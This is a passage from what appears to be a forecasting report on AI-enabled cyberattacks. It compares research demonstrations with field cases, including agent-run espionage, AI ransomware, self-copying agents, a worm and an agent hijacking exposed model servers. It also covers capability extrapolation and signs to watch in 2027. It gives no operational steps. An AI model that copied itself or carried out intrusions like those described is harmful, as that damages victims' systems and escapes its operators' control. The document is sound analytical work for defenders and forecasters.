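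| Network attacks with Incalmo, January 2025 | Espionage with Claude Code, disclosed in November 2025 | 10 months | Loose: people approved the main steps |
| Ransomware 3.0, August 2025 | None known | At least 15 months | – |
| Palisade's self-copying agents, May 2026 | Agent that hijacks exposed model servers, reported in October 2026 | 5 months | Poor: no report that it copies itself |
| Toronto worm, June 2026 | None known | At least 5 months | – |

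Only three of the five demonstrations have a matching field case, and three loosely matched pairs are too few to show a trend. The intervals seem to get shorter partly because any demonstration from 2026 that already has a match must have a short interval, as there hasn't been time for a long one. Leaving out the demonstrations without a match would make attackers look faster than they are.

The field dates show when someone noticed or disclosed an attack, so the true intervals may be shorter. There is also no evidence that attackers got these ideas from the researchers. LAMEHUG, for example, was in use before ESET found the New York University ransomware.

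Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release. This was the fastest transfer, but the table omits it because ARTEX was a finished tool rather than a demonstration. It saved attackers work immediately, whereas a criminal who wanted to use the ransomware prototype would have to make it reliable and still find a way into victims' machines. Forecasters should therefore expect attackers to adopt a convenient tool much sooner than an experimental prototype, however impressive the prototype is.

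### Extrapolating from task lengths

Many forecasts extrapolate from time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, a forecaster can calculate when it will reach any given length.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Eight-hour tasks are 30 times as long, so reaching them would take about 4.9 doublings. That would take 39 months, until about the start of 2029, at the eight-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, but only 23 months, until August 2027, at the 4.7-month doubling time it estimated in February 2026.

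By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. Even the fastest rate in AISI's range of estimates, a doubling every 4.1 months, would have put this more than a year later, in June 2027. The range showed how well the curve fitted past models, but it couldn't allow for a break in the trend. AISI warned that the curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

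Forecasts also depend on the starting year chosen for the trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Over two years, capabilities would grow about 5.5-fold at the first rate and more than 18-fold at the second.

Combining results from different studies can give a misleading growth rate. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) found that the best models in June 2025 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person six minutes. At the same success rate, the Lyptus study put models from early 2026 at about three hours. Together, the two figures would imply a doubling every seven weeks, although both studies found recent doubling times of five to six months. Peters gave each model only one attempt, while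 Lyptus allowed two million tokens and tested ten security professionals. Dean's "hacking horizon" differs from both because it counts the time a team of five top professionals would need.

Success rates are even less suitable for extrapolation because they stop at 100%. AISI reports that AI models' average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025. Another rise of the same size would take the average to about 90%, after which the tasks could measure little further progress.

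### From a test score to harm

A model with a high score causes harm only if attackers can get it, want to use it, and can make it work against real defences. Forecasters need to estimate each of these conditions separately.

Attackers' access to strong models is the easiest part to put a date on. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, which solved the Zero Energy cyber range, as Critical. If the same gap holds for Zero Energy, an open-weight model should solve it between January and April 2027. Attackers who steal accounts with AI companies may get strong models sooner, but not models that companies restrict to a few approved users.

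Whether attackers adopt an AI tool depends on how much work it saves them and whether they need the help. Craig Costello of Queensland University of Technology told Information Age that AI reduces the cost of work that smaller criminal groups once needed a specialist to do, while governments keep an advantage in long, sophisticated operations. Forecasts should therefore give separate estimates for criminals and governments.

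Low reliability matters less to an attacker with many targets. An exploit that works on one website in 50 would get into about 20 of 1,000, which may be enough for a criminal, but it would probably fail against a spy's only target, such as a ministry. Most of the exploits that followed October's PHP patches didn't work at all, so counting exploits alone would greatly exaggerate the danger.

Defences vary just as much. In 2025, the NCSC predicted that a "digital divide" would almost certainly open between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that don't. An average success rate hides that difference, because a small school without a security team could be in much more danger even if a well-defended bank is no worse off.

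Motive may explain why nobody has reported an adaptive worm in the wild. A criminal who runs agents from a server can choose victims, collect the money and stop at any time. An extortionist has little reason to give up that control to a worm, though someone who only wants to cause damage might not mind losing it.

### What should the malware evidence change?

The malware found so far gives forecasters little reason to predict more damage from each infection, because ordinary code could have done most of what attackers have asked models to do on victims' machines. Agent-run intrusions give them stronger reason to raise their estimates of how many targets a small team can attack and how quickly. Forecasters should also stop assuming that every intrusion needs a skilled person in control throughout.

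The Toronto experiment should make a self-sustaining worm seem more feasible, but the lack of field cases is evidence against one appearing very soon. That evidence is stronger the more easily investigators would notice such a worm. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers have already released one, and an 80% chance that somebody would have reported it if they had. With no report, the first probability falls to about 5%. For a quiet espionage agent with the same 20% starting probability but only a 20% chance of being noticed, it falls to about 17%.

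Several observations in 2027 would help to show whether offensive capability is growing faster.

| What to watch | Sign of faster growth | Sign of slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on Zero Energy | One solves it by April | None does by the end of the year |
| Ranges with active defenders | Models start beating defenders that stopped earlier models | Models still fail against them |
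| Exploited zero-days a month | The count stays near August's 22 or rises | The count returns to about 11 |
| Agents' logs on attackers' servers | Agents breach a larger share of targets with fewer hints | Agents attack more targets but breach a smaller share |
| Malware that calls a model | It reaches real victims and makes choices a script couldn't | It still sends fixed requests |
| Adaptive worms | Copies run their own model at several organisations | Investigators search for them and find none |

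None of these signs is conclusive alone. Defenders may find more zero-days because they look harder, and an open-weight model may solve a range because its developer trained it on similar exercises. Investigators can reduce the first problem if they count attacks by the date they happened and search the same way each year. The NCSC wrote in 2024 that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers had used AI effectively. This is a weaker sign because attacks can increase for many other reasons.

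Forecasters also need to make predictions that can be proved wrong. In November 2026, Google called it "highly likely" that attackers would keep using agent frameworks against organisations around the world, as Otto reported. Attackers were already doing so, and Google gave no number or deadline. A more useful forecast would give the probability that, by the end of 2027, two independent investigators will publish evidence of an intrusion in which an agent chose the victim, broke in and stole data with no human input after its first instruction.
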